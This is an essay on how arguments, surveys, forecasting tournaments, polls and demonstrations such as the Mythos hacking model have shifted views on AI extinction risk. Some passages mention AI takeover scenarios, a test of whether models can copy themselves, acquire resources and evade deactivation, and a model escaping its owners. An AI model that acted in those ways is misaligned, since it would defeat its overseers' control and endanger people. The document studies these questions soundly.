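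These effects all look small next to the result of a pilot by Noah Wilson, who wants to build a mass movement for AI safety. After an average of three minutes with his educational material, 79% of participants said they had become more concerned. But Wilson asked people whether they had changed, while AI Impacts asked for a number twice and compared the answers. People who have just read a warning can easily say it made them more concerned, even though they might well have given the same number before and after reading it.

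### An evening at Harvard

In March 2026, Nate Soares gave a talk at Harvard on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, formerly the Singularity Institute. He spoke for about 13 minutes, answered questions and counterarguments from the physicist Greg Kestin for 35, and then took questions from the audience. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026), which reports how the event affected the listeners, was written by the speaker and the moderator themselves.

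About 180 people came, and 89 of them answered both questionnaires. They chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, assuming that AI companies carry on largely unimpeded. Taking the middle of each range, the average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The result depended heavily on how much people had already heard about the subject:

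| Familiarity before the talk | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own description | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

A twelve-point shift is large for one evening, but the ranges in the middle of the scale are 20 points wide. Nine of the 15 newcomers moved, typically by one range, and the other six didn't move. The apparent reversal among the experts comes from two people. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have got more out of the counterarguments, such as the possibility that language models are easier to align because they learn from human writing. That is plausible, but two people are too few to establish it.

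There was no control group, and social pressure may have affected the answers even though the questionnaire was anonymous. The audience was also unusual, since these were people who had chosen to attend a talk arguing that everyone will die. Their median estimate was already around 50% before Soares spoke, while the median among AI researchers in a 2023 survey was 5% for a similar question.

Before the talk, the newcomers were about as worried as the people who already knew the arguments well. If hearing the arguments adds a lasting 12 points, the people who had heard them before should have arrived with higher estimates. The effect may fade, or newcomers who choose to attend such a talk may already be unusually worried for people who know so little about the subject. In the second case, the comparison tells us little about how long the effect lasts. Kestin and Soares would have needed a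 later questionnaire to find out.

### People who build the systems

Newcomers can move a long way partly because they have no settled opinion to give up. Machine-learning researchers usually have one, and they also have their own preferences about arguments. In a 2022 pilot, Vael Gates and Collin Burns showed 28 researchers introductory readings on AI safety, and the researchers preferred the more technical and less philosophical ones.

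Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with a graduate-level or professional background in AI. Many did not know basic terms from the safety debate. For example, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard of it. This is a central term in the debate for the idea that very different goals can call for the same means, as in Hinton's story of the baby and the spoon. The experts who knew the term best were less inclined to call catastrophic risks overstated.

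Field infers that some scepticism comes from not having read the literature. But the correlation for instrumental convergence was only −0.23, so familiarity with that term accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. The causation may also run the other way, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety. About a tenth of Field's sample worked in AI safety, and they were much more familiar with the terms and much more worried than everyone else.

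Field also ran an experiment, which is a better test of whether reading changes minds. He randomly gave each expert one of four passages. One was by Russell, one was from Joy's 2000 essay, and one was from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, a vivid account of rapid AI progress. The fourth was an ordinary *Wired* article that mentioned neither human-level AI nor existential risk. The experts rated their agreement with nine statements before and after reading. They seemed to become slightly more concerned, but Field could not distinguish the change from noise.

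Field interprets this as resistance to changing one's mind, but the experiment was too small to show that. Only 87 people got past the reading, about 22 for each passage, and the reading took less than five minutes. Of the 1,090 people Field emailed, 111 responded, and they may well differ from the rest. Some participants gave reasons for resisting. One objected to extrapolating "naively from a graph" and added that anyone who could safely do so would be rich from the stock market.

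### Four months of paid argument

A few minutes of reading is a poor test of arguments that took Carlsmith years to absorb. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, gave people much more time and paid them to persuade one another. It had 169 participants (Karger 2023, *Forecasting existential risks*). Roughly half were superforecasters, generalists with a record of accurate forecasts on short-range questions. The rest were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats and other dangers. The tournament ended a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

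The economist Ezra Karger, who helped run the tournament, described its four stages in an interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). Participants first made forecasts alone, then revised them in teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. The organisers next merged these into mixed teams, and finally each team looked at the other teams' forecasts. At every stage participants wrote down their reasons, which came to more than five million words. Teammates voted on whose comments had helped most, and the winners received cash.

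The AI experts started with a 6% probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 and finished with 3%. The superforecasters went from 0.5% to 0.38%. The gap in percentage points roughly halved, but the experts' estimate was still about eight times the superforecasters', down from twelve times at the start. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that persuasion was "largely a wash", and that even the experts' drop might have been a reaction to the news.

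Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, write that the lack of movement would be puzzling if the participants were Bayesians working methodically through the evidence, but less so if people look for support for what they already think when they face little risk of an embarrassing failure. They point out that participants who were very worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years, when events could soon prove them wrong. The same people overestimated how worried others were. But an honest forecaster might also make extreme forecasts only for the distant future, if she expected AI to be harmless until it was much more capable. Caution did not guarantee accuracy either. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, both groups underestimated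 how fast AI would improve, the superforecasters more so.

Some participants gave a more mundane explanation, that the format made it hard to change minds. In the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, one said that many conversations had changed their mind, but never one in a comment thread where people replied at different times. Another had spent 90 minutes on a single forecast about pandemics, then usually waited more than a week for feedback from a dozen mostly anonymous users. Half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. A sceptic who commented on Astral Codex Ten thought that most of the worried participants had only a superficial understanding of machine learning.

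In Karger's example of a bad exchange, an expert would base a forecast on the numbers in a book by the philosopher Toby Ord, and a superforecaster would reply that this was one philosopher's opinion, not evidence. In better exchanges, someone pointed out a fact that a teammate had forgotten, and the teammate changed their forecast.

The experts were not typical of their fields. About 42% of them, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long taken AI risk seriously. Some of these experts had probably heard the case for worry many times, so the tournament would have given them more new reasons for calm than for alarm.

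### Eight weeks with the other side

In April and May 2023, Karger and his colleagues tried again with a format that addressed several of these complaints. They recruited 22 people with strongly opposed views, 11 on each side, and asked them to work out together why they disagreed, a method called adversarial collaboration. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts. The concerned participants were all experts, recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project, and by others in effective altruism. For eight weeks, participants read background material, wrote to each other and talked on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

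Sceptics and concerned participants forecast the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The researchers defined this as human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with either fewer than a million people or a world economy smaller than $1 trillion a year. A world where billions of people live comfortably under the permanent rule of machines would not count. The median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12% among sceptics and fell from 25% to 20% among concerned participants.

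Even the fall from 25% to 20% was only partly due to argument. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because policymakers and the public had started paying attention to AI risk after GPT-4 came out. Those three had changed their minds about the response claim because of something they saw in the news.

Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain their failure to agree. Both sides also thought powerful AI would probably arrive this century. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the concerned group 88%, that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in at least 95% of economically relevant domains. They disagreed about how long it would take AI to go far beyond human abilities in every relevant domain, how common dangerous goals would be in such systems, how hard it would be to kill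 everyone, and how well society would respond.

In Karger's view, the two sides disagreed strongly about when AI would become dangerous. Over a thousand years, and counting a broader range of disasters, including the death of half of humanity or a severe loss of wellbeing, the sceptics put the chance of a bad outcome at 30% and the concerned group put it at 40%. Many sceptics considered even their own low estimates for this century worryingly high.

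The two groups also reasoned differently. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and the concerned participants from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after people arrived. The concerned participants also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several logical steps, which the sceptics doubted were much use for predicting the future.

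Suppose the case for catastrophe has six steps that must all hold. Someone who gives each step a 76% chance, assuming the previous ones hold, puts the chance of catastrophe at about 19%. Someone who gives each step 33% puts it at about 0.13%. If an argument then makes the second person certain of one step, her estimate rises only to about 0.4%. She has fully accepted one of the six steps, but her overall estimate has moved so little that she still looks like someone who can't be persuaded.

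The participants also looked for cruxes, meaning events by 2030 that would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR, an independent organisation that tests AI systems, would conclude that the most advanced models could copy themselves, acquire resources and evade deactivation. On average, learning the answer would narrow the gap between the groups by only about one percentage point. The average is small partly because the sceptics thought such a finding had only about a 1% chance of happening. If it did, they expected to raise their estimate of the chance of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%. They therefore expected one alarming test result to move them far more than eight weeks of argument had, although people may be wrong about how they will react to evidence.

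The researchers picked these participants because they disagreed strongly, so the result doesn't show that superforecasters in general can't be persuaded. It is better evidence that even patient, well-informed discussion does little to change firm opinions. Karger saw no evidence that the participants would have agreed after 1,000 hours.

### Why the averages are small

Small average effects could mean that the arguments are weak, that the audience is stubborn, or that people are sensibly cautious because they know they are bad at spotting flaws. To tell these explanations apart, an experimenter would have to vary the quality of the arguments and check whether better ones moved people further. The music text was a crude attempt at this. People raised their estimates less after reading it than after most of the real arguments, which is mildly encouraging, but two of the real arguments had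 even less effect.

A small average change can also include large changes in a few people. Suppose a book moves one reader in forty from 10% to 60% and leaves the other 39 unchanged. The average rises by 1.25 points, nearly the same as in the AI Impacts poll. That result would disappoint a campaigner who needs a majority, but the book would have persuaded 25 of every thousand readers.

Some of the measured change may also be in the numbers people give rather than in what they believe. For the tournament project, Karger's team asked several hundred members of the public for the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median answer was 2%. The team then showed the same people a list of eight or ten unlikely events with their true probabilities and asked again. The median fell by a factor of 600,000, to one in 30 million. When the team removed the smallest probabilities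 from the list, several people chose the new smallest one. Karger also mentions Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, who called herself an optimist about AI and put the chance of extinction at about 15%. If a list of examples can change an answer that much, a shift of one or two points after an argument is hard to interpret. Experts with settled views may be less suggestible, but the team had not yet tried the list on them.

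Most of these researchers asked their last question within minutes or months after presenting the argument, and an argument can take longer than that to have its effect. If somebody had surveyed Bengio just before and just after he read *Human Compatible*, his answers would probably have shown little change. The survey could not have measured whatever the book contributed to his alarm more than three years later.

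## What have demonstrations of AI changed in people's views?

AI Impacts, which ran the polls on short written arguments, asked AI researchers nearly identical questions in 2016, in the summer of 2022 and in October 2023. ChatGPT and GPT-4 both came out between the last two surveys. Comparing those two surveys is the nearest substitute for a controlled experiment on how ChatGPT affected researchers' views, which nobody could run because OpenAI released it to everyone at once.

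### AI researchers before and after ChatGPT

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 2,778 people who had recently published at six leading AI venues. Respondents estimated when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In 2016 the combined forecast gave this a 50% chance by 2061. That date moved one year earlier over the next six years, to 2060, and then 13 years earlier in the following 14 months, to 2047.

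Researchers also estimated the chance that future advances in AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the species. The median answer was 5% in 2022 and 5% in 2023, and the mean barely moved, from 15.7% to 16.2%. Another group, chosen at random, estimated the chance of the same outcome from a failure to control advanced AI in particular. Their median was 10% in both years. (A failure of control is only one way for AI to cause extinction, so it can't really be the likelier of the two, and the higher figure is a warning about how much the wording matters.)

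AI Impacts tested the danger claim most directly by asking researchers to assume that machines of this kind will exist and to say how good or bad the long-run result would be. The median chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, again stayed at 5%. The mean fell from 14% to 9%, and the share who gave at least a 10% chance fell from 48% to 38%. So the typical researcher came to expect the machines more than a decade sooner, but didn't think they would be any more dangerous. In all three waves, the median researcher also gave the argument for I. J. Good's intelligence explosion about an even chance of being broadly correct.

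This looks like Bengio's case, where a chatbot changed his mind about timing first, except that most researchers changed their minds only about timing. But the steady medians don't show that they ignored the news, because neither of the extinction questions repeated in 2023 had a deadline. A researcher who expected the machines in 2060, and gave them a 5% chance of ending in disaster, should still answer 5% if she now expects them in 2047, unless she thinks faster development is itself dangerous. AI Impacts added a version limited to the next hundred years only in 2023, so there is no earlier figure to compare it with.

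The size of the change in timing is also less certain than "13 years" suggests. A separate group of researchers forecast when machines would be able to do every occupation, which sounds almost the same as every task. Their 50% date was 2116, almost 70 years later, though it had also moved closer, from 2164. For every task, the 50% point was 17 years away when researchers named a year for a given probability, but 34 years away when they named a probability for a given year. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that the dates also depend on judgements about how to fit a curve to each person's answers and how to combine the curves. These differences cast more doubt on the year 2047 than on the direction of the change, since even 34 years was shorter than the 37 years of the combined forecast in 2022.

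Forecasts for concrete tasks moved much less. Of the 32 tasks that AI Impacts asked about in both years, researchers expected 21 sooner and 11 later, and the average date moved by only one year. They thought most of these tasks were less than ten years off, which left little room for a large change. Still, it is a bit odd that researchers who had just seen GPT-4 changed their forecasts for individual tasks so much less than their forecasts for all human work.

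ChatGPT may not fully explain the new dates. AI Impacts did not follow the same individuals from one wave to the next, and in 2023 it invited authors from six venues, up from two. Where Grace and colleagues checked, researchers from the original two venues had very similar opinions to the rest, so the wider invitation probably explains little. Testimony is harder to rule out. By October 2023, researchers had also heard Hinton and Bengio speak out and had seen thousands of colleagues sign open letters, which could have made them expect advanced AI sooner. But those warnings were largely about danger, so the 5% estimate should have gone up if they had persuaded the typical researcher.

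Some critics distrust the 5% figure because they suspect the survey leaned towards alarm, as Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports. AI Impacts' *FAQ* replies that the invitation didn't mention risk, and that respondents who had hardly thought about the subject also gave a median of 5%. The dispute matters less for a comparison between years, because a constant bias can't explain a change, and a bias could hide a real change only if it happened to shift by a similar amount in the opposite direction.

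Researchers' support for AI safety work grew before ChatGPT and levelled off after its release. According to AI Impacts, a third of researchers in both 2022 and 2023 wanted society to give "much more" priority to research on the safety of AI, more than double the share in 2016. Researchers had mostly arguments to go on between 2016 and 2022, but AI also advanced a lot in those years, so the increase can't be attributed to arguments alone.

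AI Impacts ran another wave in 2024, but in October 2025 it still described the results as "coming soon". *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from April 2026, relies on the 2023 wave. This is unfortunate, because AI has improved far more since GPT-4 than it did between the two earlier waves. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) hints at a later change. It reports on a different survey, in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems. In 2023, only 35% of AI Impacts' respondents said that slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. The questions and samples are too different to say how much of the gap reflects a change of mind.

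### How much faster progress would worry experts

A forecaster can also say in advance how a demonstration would affect her. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports on a panel that answered between 19 May and 10 June 2026. AI experts estimated the chance that AI would directly cause a catastrophe that killed more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. They did so for a world where AI in 2030 is merely a capable assistant to human workers, and for one where it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The medians were:

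| Progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 30% chance and slow progress a 70% chance, and puts the risk for the century at 10% if progress is rapid and 2% if it is slow. Her overall estimate is (0.3 × 10%) + (0.7 × 2%) = 4.4%. If machines can do everything by 2030, she should raise her estimate to 10%, even if she has read no new arguments.

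These experts think that fast progress is itself a reason to expect disaster, and both the optimists and the pessimists among them said this is because it leaves society less time to adapt. Timing and danger therefore can't be neatly separated, since the timing claim affects the danger through the response claim. This may also help explain why the researchers in 2023 didn't become more worried. A move from 2060 to 2047 still leaves decades to prepare, while the panel's rapid scenario leaves less than four years.

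Under the definition used here, a disaster that killed a billion people and left everyone else in charge of their lives would count, but a bloodless and permanent takeover by machines would not. The forecasts also describe how experts expect to think, which may differ from how they will actually think. People who are asked about slow and fast scenarios side by side can easily feel that they ought to give two different numbers.

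### The public since 2021

Pollsters have rarely asked the public the same question about AI for long enough to include the years before ChatGPT, as Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* (2026) observes. One of the exceptions comes from the Pew Research Center, a polling organisation in Washington, which asks Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them feel more excited or more concerned. The exact dates are in Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026), and the results by age in Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026). The percentages who felt more concerned than excited were:

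| Survey | All adults | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37 | 31 | 34 | 41 | 43 |
| December 2022 | 38 | 29 | 34 | 43 | 45 |
| August 2023 | 52 | 42 | 48 | 59 | 61 |
| August 2024 | 51 | 39 | 47 | 56 | 59 |
| June 2025 | 50 | 47 | 48 | 52 | 56 |
| June 2026 | 52 | 55 | 51 | 47 | 59 |

Pew worded the question a little differently in 2021. The December 2022 survey took place about two weeks after ChatGPT came out, when most people had not yet tried it, and the survey found almost no change. By August 2023, concern had risen by 14 points, with similar increases in every age group.

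Over the next three years, the total hardly changed, even though AI became much more capable and people saw much more of it. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that the share of adults who use ChatGPT had more than doubled since 2023, and that a quarter of adults used some chatbot every day. If seeing AI work were enough to make people worry, the total should have kept rising. Perhaps the public learned in early 2023 that capable AI existed, and later models only confirmed it.

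But the total stayed flat because two large changes offset each other. Between 2023 and 2026, concern rose by 13 points among adults under 30 and fell by 12 among people aged 50 to 64. The young may have been reacting to the job market. The share of under-30s who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years rose from 61% in 2024 to 73% in 2026. Workers of all ages have also become more worried about their own jobs. In a Quinnipiac University (2026) poll, 30% of employed Americans were very or somewhat concerned that AI might make their job obsolete, compared with 21% a year earlier and 24% in May 2023. If people are watching colleagues lose work, they are responding to a demonstration of AI's effects rather than its fluency, but if they are reading about layoffs, they are responding to something closer to testimony.

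Unlike the evidence above, polls by the firm YouGov address catastrophe. YouGov (2023) asked Americans how concerned they were that AI would cause the end of the human race. In April 2023, soon after the open letter that Bengio signed, 46% were very or somewhat concerned. In November the figure was 43%, a difference that could be noise. It had fallen to 36% by late 2024, according to MarketingProfs, then rose between March and June 2025 (YouGov, 2025). The series has no figure from before ChatGPT. But AI didn't become less capable between spring 2023 and the end of 2024, so its abilities can't explain why concern fell. More likely, people worry about extinction when prominent people are warning of it, and worry less when the news turns to other subjects.

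The warnings returned in 2026, when the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for slower development. Soon afterwards, in September, The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) described a poll for Politico in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI would eventually destroy humanity, including 17% who thought it almost certain. About half of respondents thought that AI leaders who issue such warnings believe them, and 26% thought the warnings were marketing. The same month, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people.

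These answers are poor evidence of people's credences. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked members of the public for the chance that, by the end of 2050, an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. They gave it 35%, about half the superforecasters' figure. This is hard to reconcile with more than a third of the public seeing a "significant" or "almost certain" risk that AI destroys everyone, unless most of those people expect no such event by the end of 2050 or use words like "significant" loosely. The risk also doesn't seem to worry people much. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters in which 27% said that AI would probably drive humanity extinct, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. Carlsmith was in a similar state before the danger felt real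 to him, although he had already changed his career.

### Claude Mythos Preview and the US government

In early 2026, the US government was very unreceptive to arguments about AI risk. On the first day of his second term, President Trump had revoked Joe Biden's order requiring AI companies to test new models for safety and share the results before release. In February 2025, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, spoke of a "doomer industrial complex". Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* recounts this history and adds that officials were still pressing Republican lawmakers in Nebraska and Tennessee to weaken or drop AI safety bills a month before the government changed course.

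In April 2026, Anthropic finished Claude Mythos Preview and restricted it to selected organisations because it was unusually good at hacking. It could write exploits, programs that use a flaw in other software to break in. The US government decided that this made the model a national security risk. The National Security Agency, which does much of the government's hacking, began using Mythos to search for flaws in Microsoft's products, so at least some officials were watching it work and not just reading Anthropic's description.

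The government acted quickly. The White House opposed Anthropic's plan to give the model to about 120 companies instead of about 50. It discussed an executive order to set up a working group on oversight, with a formal review of new models as one option. Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give the Commerce Department early access to their models, an arrangement much like the one Trump had abolished. On 12 June, the government issued an export-control directive that suspended all foreign nationals' access to two newer Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. In a Forecasting Research Institute survey that had closed two days earlier, the median expert gave a 50% chance that the US, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. The directive didn't count as such a restriction because both models were already out.

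The demonstration persuaded the administration of the harm it showed, but apparently of little else. An export control keeps a dangerous tool out of the wrong hands, which makes sense only if the tool does what its user wants. It would do nothing about a model that escaped its American owners. The Express Tribune reported in September that Trump was still dismissing warnings that AI threatens human existence, while the heads of the leading companies were making them.

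The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) and found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the existing trend. It could not establish how much better the model was in practice at finding them. The jump was a meaningful surprise, but anyone who had extended the trend in 2025 would have expected a model this good by about November 2026. A government that had been following the trend would have brought its plans forward by seven months. This one reversed its policy instead, which suggests that it either hadn't been looking at the trend or hadn't believed it.

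Officials had other reasons to act. The White House said it also worried that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve government customers if it gave more companies access, which Anthropic denied. The administration was already fighting the company in court, having tried to label it a "supply chain risk" for refusing to let the Pentagon put its models to "all lawful use". Some officials were working to remove Anthropic's models from government while others tried to get Mythos into more agencies. Public anger about data centers was putting Trump at odds with his own voters. Critics suspected that the White House wanted a review process to punish models it considered "woke" or to extract favors from companies.

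Platformer's columnist credits Mythos with the administration's change in policy, writing, "What changed? Mythos." He discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, and he had called the earlier policy negligent, so he might welcome this explanation. The dates fit it, though. The quarrel with Anthropic gave officials a reason to obstruct that company, but not to start reviewing models from Google and Microsoft.

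Events like these can also reassure people who already worried about AI. In 2023, government attention after GPT-4 reassured some of the concerned forecasters.

### Learning from description and from experience

Psychologists have long studied why a danger people have read about affects them differently from one they have experienced. In *Decisions from Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004), Hertwig, Barron and colleagues offered students a choice between losing 3 points for certain and taking a 10% chance of losing 32. The gamble is slightly worse on average. Of the students who read a description of the odds, 64% took the certain loss. Others learned the odds by pressing buttons on a screen as often as they liked and seeing the results before they chose. Only 28% of them took the certain loss.

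Much of the difference comes from small samples. Someone who tries the gamble seven times has a 48% chance (0.9⁷) of never seeing the big loss, and if she doesn't see it, she will naturally think the gamble safer than it is. On this account, experience of AI should often make people calmer about catastrophe. Anyone who uses a chatbot every day has had hundreds of conversations in which nothing terrible happened, and nobody has seen AI cause a global catastrophe. This would fit the flat results in Pew's surveys while chatbot use was doubling, and the researchers' lower mean estimates in 2023, although neither survey was designed to test it.

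It would also fit the government's reaction to Mythos. People had described the danger of AI-assisted hacking for years, and then the government saw an example of this rare event.

Experiments give little support to a more popular explanation, vividness, the idea that a striking image persuades where a dry statement doesn't. *Stalking the Elusive "Vividness" Effect* (Taylor and Thompson, 1982) reviewed studies of it and found that vivid messages were mostly no more persuasive than dull ones. Perhaps this is because people in a laboratory have to read the dull message as well. Outside, they can ignore it, so a chatbot that two hundred million people will try can reach many who would never read a book by Russell.

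Climate change is the closest parallel, because it is also a slow danger that scientists described long before most people could notice it. Egan and Mullin, in *Turning Personal Experience into Political Attitudes* (2012), matched opinion polls to the local weather. For about every 3°F that the past week had been above normal, Americans were about one percentage point more likely to say there was solid evidence of global warming. At that rate, a week 10°F above normal would add about three points, compared with the 14 that Pew found in the first eight months of ChatGPT. Even three points is too many, because a warm week in one town is almost no evidence about the planet. A machine that can hold a conversation did at least give people real evidence about machines.

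## Which kind of change has followed the evidence more closely?

Someone whose views on AI follow the evidence changes her mind when the evidence arrives, and by about as much as it warrants. She would not have changed it without that evidence, and she moves back if later evidence points the other way. This gives four tests: timing, size, discrimination and willingness to move back. Discrimination is the easiest to overlook. A forecaster who predicts rain every morning is right about every storm, but nobody can learn from him whether it will rain.

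### Reasons to distrust a good argument

Scott Alexander, whose readers took part in the experiment with five essays, had earlier explained in "Epistemic Learned Helplessness" why he often ignores arguments he can't refute. He had read Immanuel Velikovsky, who rewrote ancient history to fit a theory of near-collisions between planets, and found him convincing. Then Velikovsky's critics convinced him so thoroughly that he felt stupid, and the replies to the critics won him back. He concluded that in a subject he didn't know well, he couldn't tell a sound argument from a clever bad one, so he would do better to go along with the experts.

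Demonstrations can avoid this difficulty. A program either plays good checkers or it doesn't, however eloquent its maker is, so waiting for the program filters out a lot of bad reasoning about what machines can do. Alexander admits that his policy has a drawback, since somebody has to notice when the accepted view is wrong. He thinks people who can't shrug off an argument are more likely to become cranks or terrorists, but he is glad for this reason that some exist. The policy is also hard to apply to AI because the experts disagree.

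Ben Garfinkel had more specific doubts in *How sure are we about this AI stuff?* (2018). He thought AI safety was well worth working on but that the published arguments for an existential catastrophe were not decisive. Most of them involved a similar scenario, in which a single system suddenly becomes far more capable than anything else, its makers give it a simple goal, and it pursues the goal in a way they never intended. In the best-known version, the owner of a paperclip factory tells such a system to maximise production, and it turns the world's resources into paperclips.

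Garfinkel saw no clear reason to expect such a sudden jump. He also pointed out that developers of machine-learning systems give them feedback from the start, and the systems' abilities grow under that feedback, whereas in the story developers finish a capable mind and then give it a goal. He didn't see why human wishes should be especially hard for a machine to learn just because nobody can write them down precisely. Machines had learned to recognise faces, even though nobody can write down exactly how to do that either.

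Chatbots now usually grasp what a person means by a vague request, which largely bears out his last point. Defenders of the older argument answer that they always expected a superintelligence to understand people and doubted only that it would care. That is a fair answer, but it means giving up the version many readers took away, in which the machine simply misunderstands.

In 2018, Garfinkel could find very few sceptical experts who had written out where they thought the arguments went wrong. A reader in Alexander's position could therefore read the arguments but hardly any rebuttals. Garfinkel also worried that the community of people who already believed the arguments could drift a long way in their views without noticing, because they get almost no feedback on beliefs about the distant future. He suggested watching for "justification drift", where people stay just as interested in AI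 while their reasons change.

Changing one's reasons can also be a sign of learning, and someone who still gave exactly the same reasons after the rise of deep learning would look worse. A better check is whether a person's credence falls when she loses a reason. If she is at 50% largely because she expects a sudden jump, and she stops expecting one, her credence should stay below 50% until she finds another reason. If it never falls, her credence probably didn't depend on the jump.

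### How the early forecasts turned out

Garfinkel returned to the subject in 2022, when Yudkowsky had begun to write that AI was virtually certain to kill everyone. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* lists Yudkowsky's bolder forecasts, a selection Garfinkel himself called cherry-picked. In 1999, when he was about 20, Yudkowsky guessed that nanotechnology, meaning machines that build things atom by atom, would arrive by 2010. He expected people to destroy themselves with it unless superintelligence came first. In 2001, he expected his own small team to build an AI that would surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, "probably around 2008 or 2010". Neither technology arrived by those dates. Flare, a new programming language that the Singularity Institute was then promoting, also failed. It was supposed to solve problems that no other language realistically could.

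In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky pictured "a brain in a box in a basement". A small team would combine a few deep insights, write a program on modest hardware, and watch it rewrite itself into something far more capable than they were. When Hanson pressed him on how large the jump might be, he said that economic output could plausibly grow by twenty orders of magnitude in little more than a week. Hanson thought computing power and data would matter more than insights. He didn't foresee deep learning either, but the language models that alarmed Bengio and Hinton needed enormous amounts of computing power and data.

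A cherry-picked list can't show how often Yudkowsky was right, and he has disowned what he wrote before 2003. Garfinkel still counts the nanotechnology forecast because, like the later one about AI, it predicted that a new technology would very probably kill everyone soon. The forecast also makes Yudkowsky's fear of extinction weaker evidence about AI than the fear of someone who rarely expects the end of the world, because in 1999 he feared extinction from a technology that then failed to appear.

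Bill Joy's record is more mixed. Nobody has built the self-copying molecular machines that he feared in 2000. He expected molecular electronics to keep computers improving, but silicon chips kept improving without it. Later evidence fits his fear of engineered organisms better. In 2025, OpenAI changed its rating from medium to high for the risk that its models would help people make biological and similar weapons. The criterion was, roughly, whether a model could give meaningful help to someone with only basic training. Joy had worried about small groups with the right knowledge, and a chatbot can supply some of that knowledge. But he expected the danger to come from several technologies at once, and his only prediction with a date that can be checked was that computers would be powerful enough for humanlike robots by 2030.

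One AI safety researcher, replying to Garfinkel under *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates*, called a mixed record "the price of entry" for people who break new ground. The researcher argued that only thinkers who never forecast anything important avoid embarrassing forecasts, and that Yudkowsky deserves credit for the general direction of his views even if he is too confident in his numbers. The researcher's main evidence was that the effective altruism community had moved strongly towards Yudkowsky's views over the previous decade. This is weak evidence, because Yudkowsky's reputation was one of the reasons the community moved.

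Events since then support the reply better than the researcher could in 2022. Machines have become much more capable, and sooner than most experts expected. But a prediction of "rapid progress" is easy to satisfy. I. J. Good thought an ultraintelligent machine was more likely than not to exist by 2000, and anyone who keeps predicting powerful AI within twenty years will eventually be right. The early thinkers were right that the question would become urgent within a lifetime, but wrong about most of their dates and about how people would build the machines. Nobody knows yet whether they were right about catastrophe.

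Garfinkel accepts that Yudkowsky was unusually original but denies that this makes his probability estimates reliable, because one way to be first with an idea is to be too confident in it before there is enough evidence. He adds that someone who accepts an idea after dismissing it has at least given some evidence of an open mind, which is a small point in favour of the converts of 2023.

### Forecasters who went on record

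Better evidence comes from people who gave probabilities that someone could later check. The tournament of 2022, in which superforecasters and experts tried to persuade one another, included questions about how well AI would do on four tests by dates that have now passed. The Forecasting Research Institute has reported the probability that each group gave to what actually happened:

| Test | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
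|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
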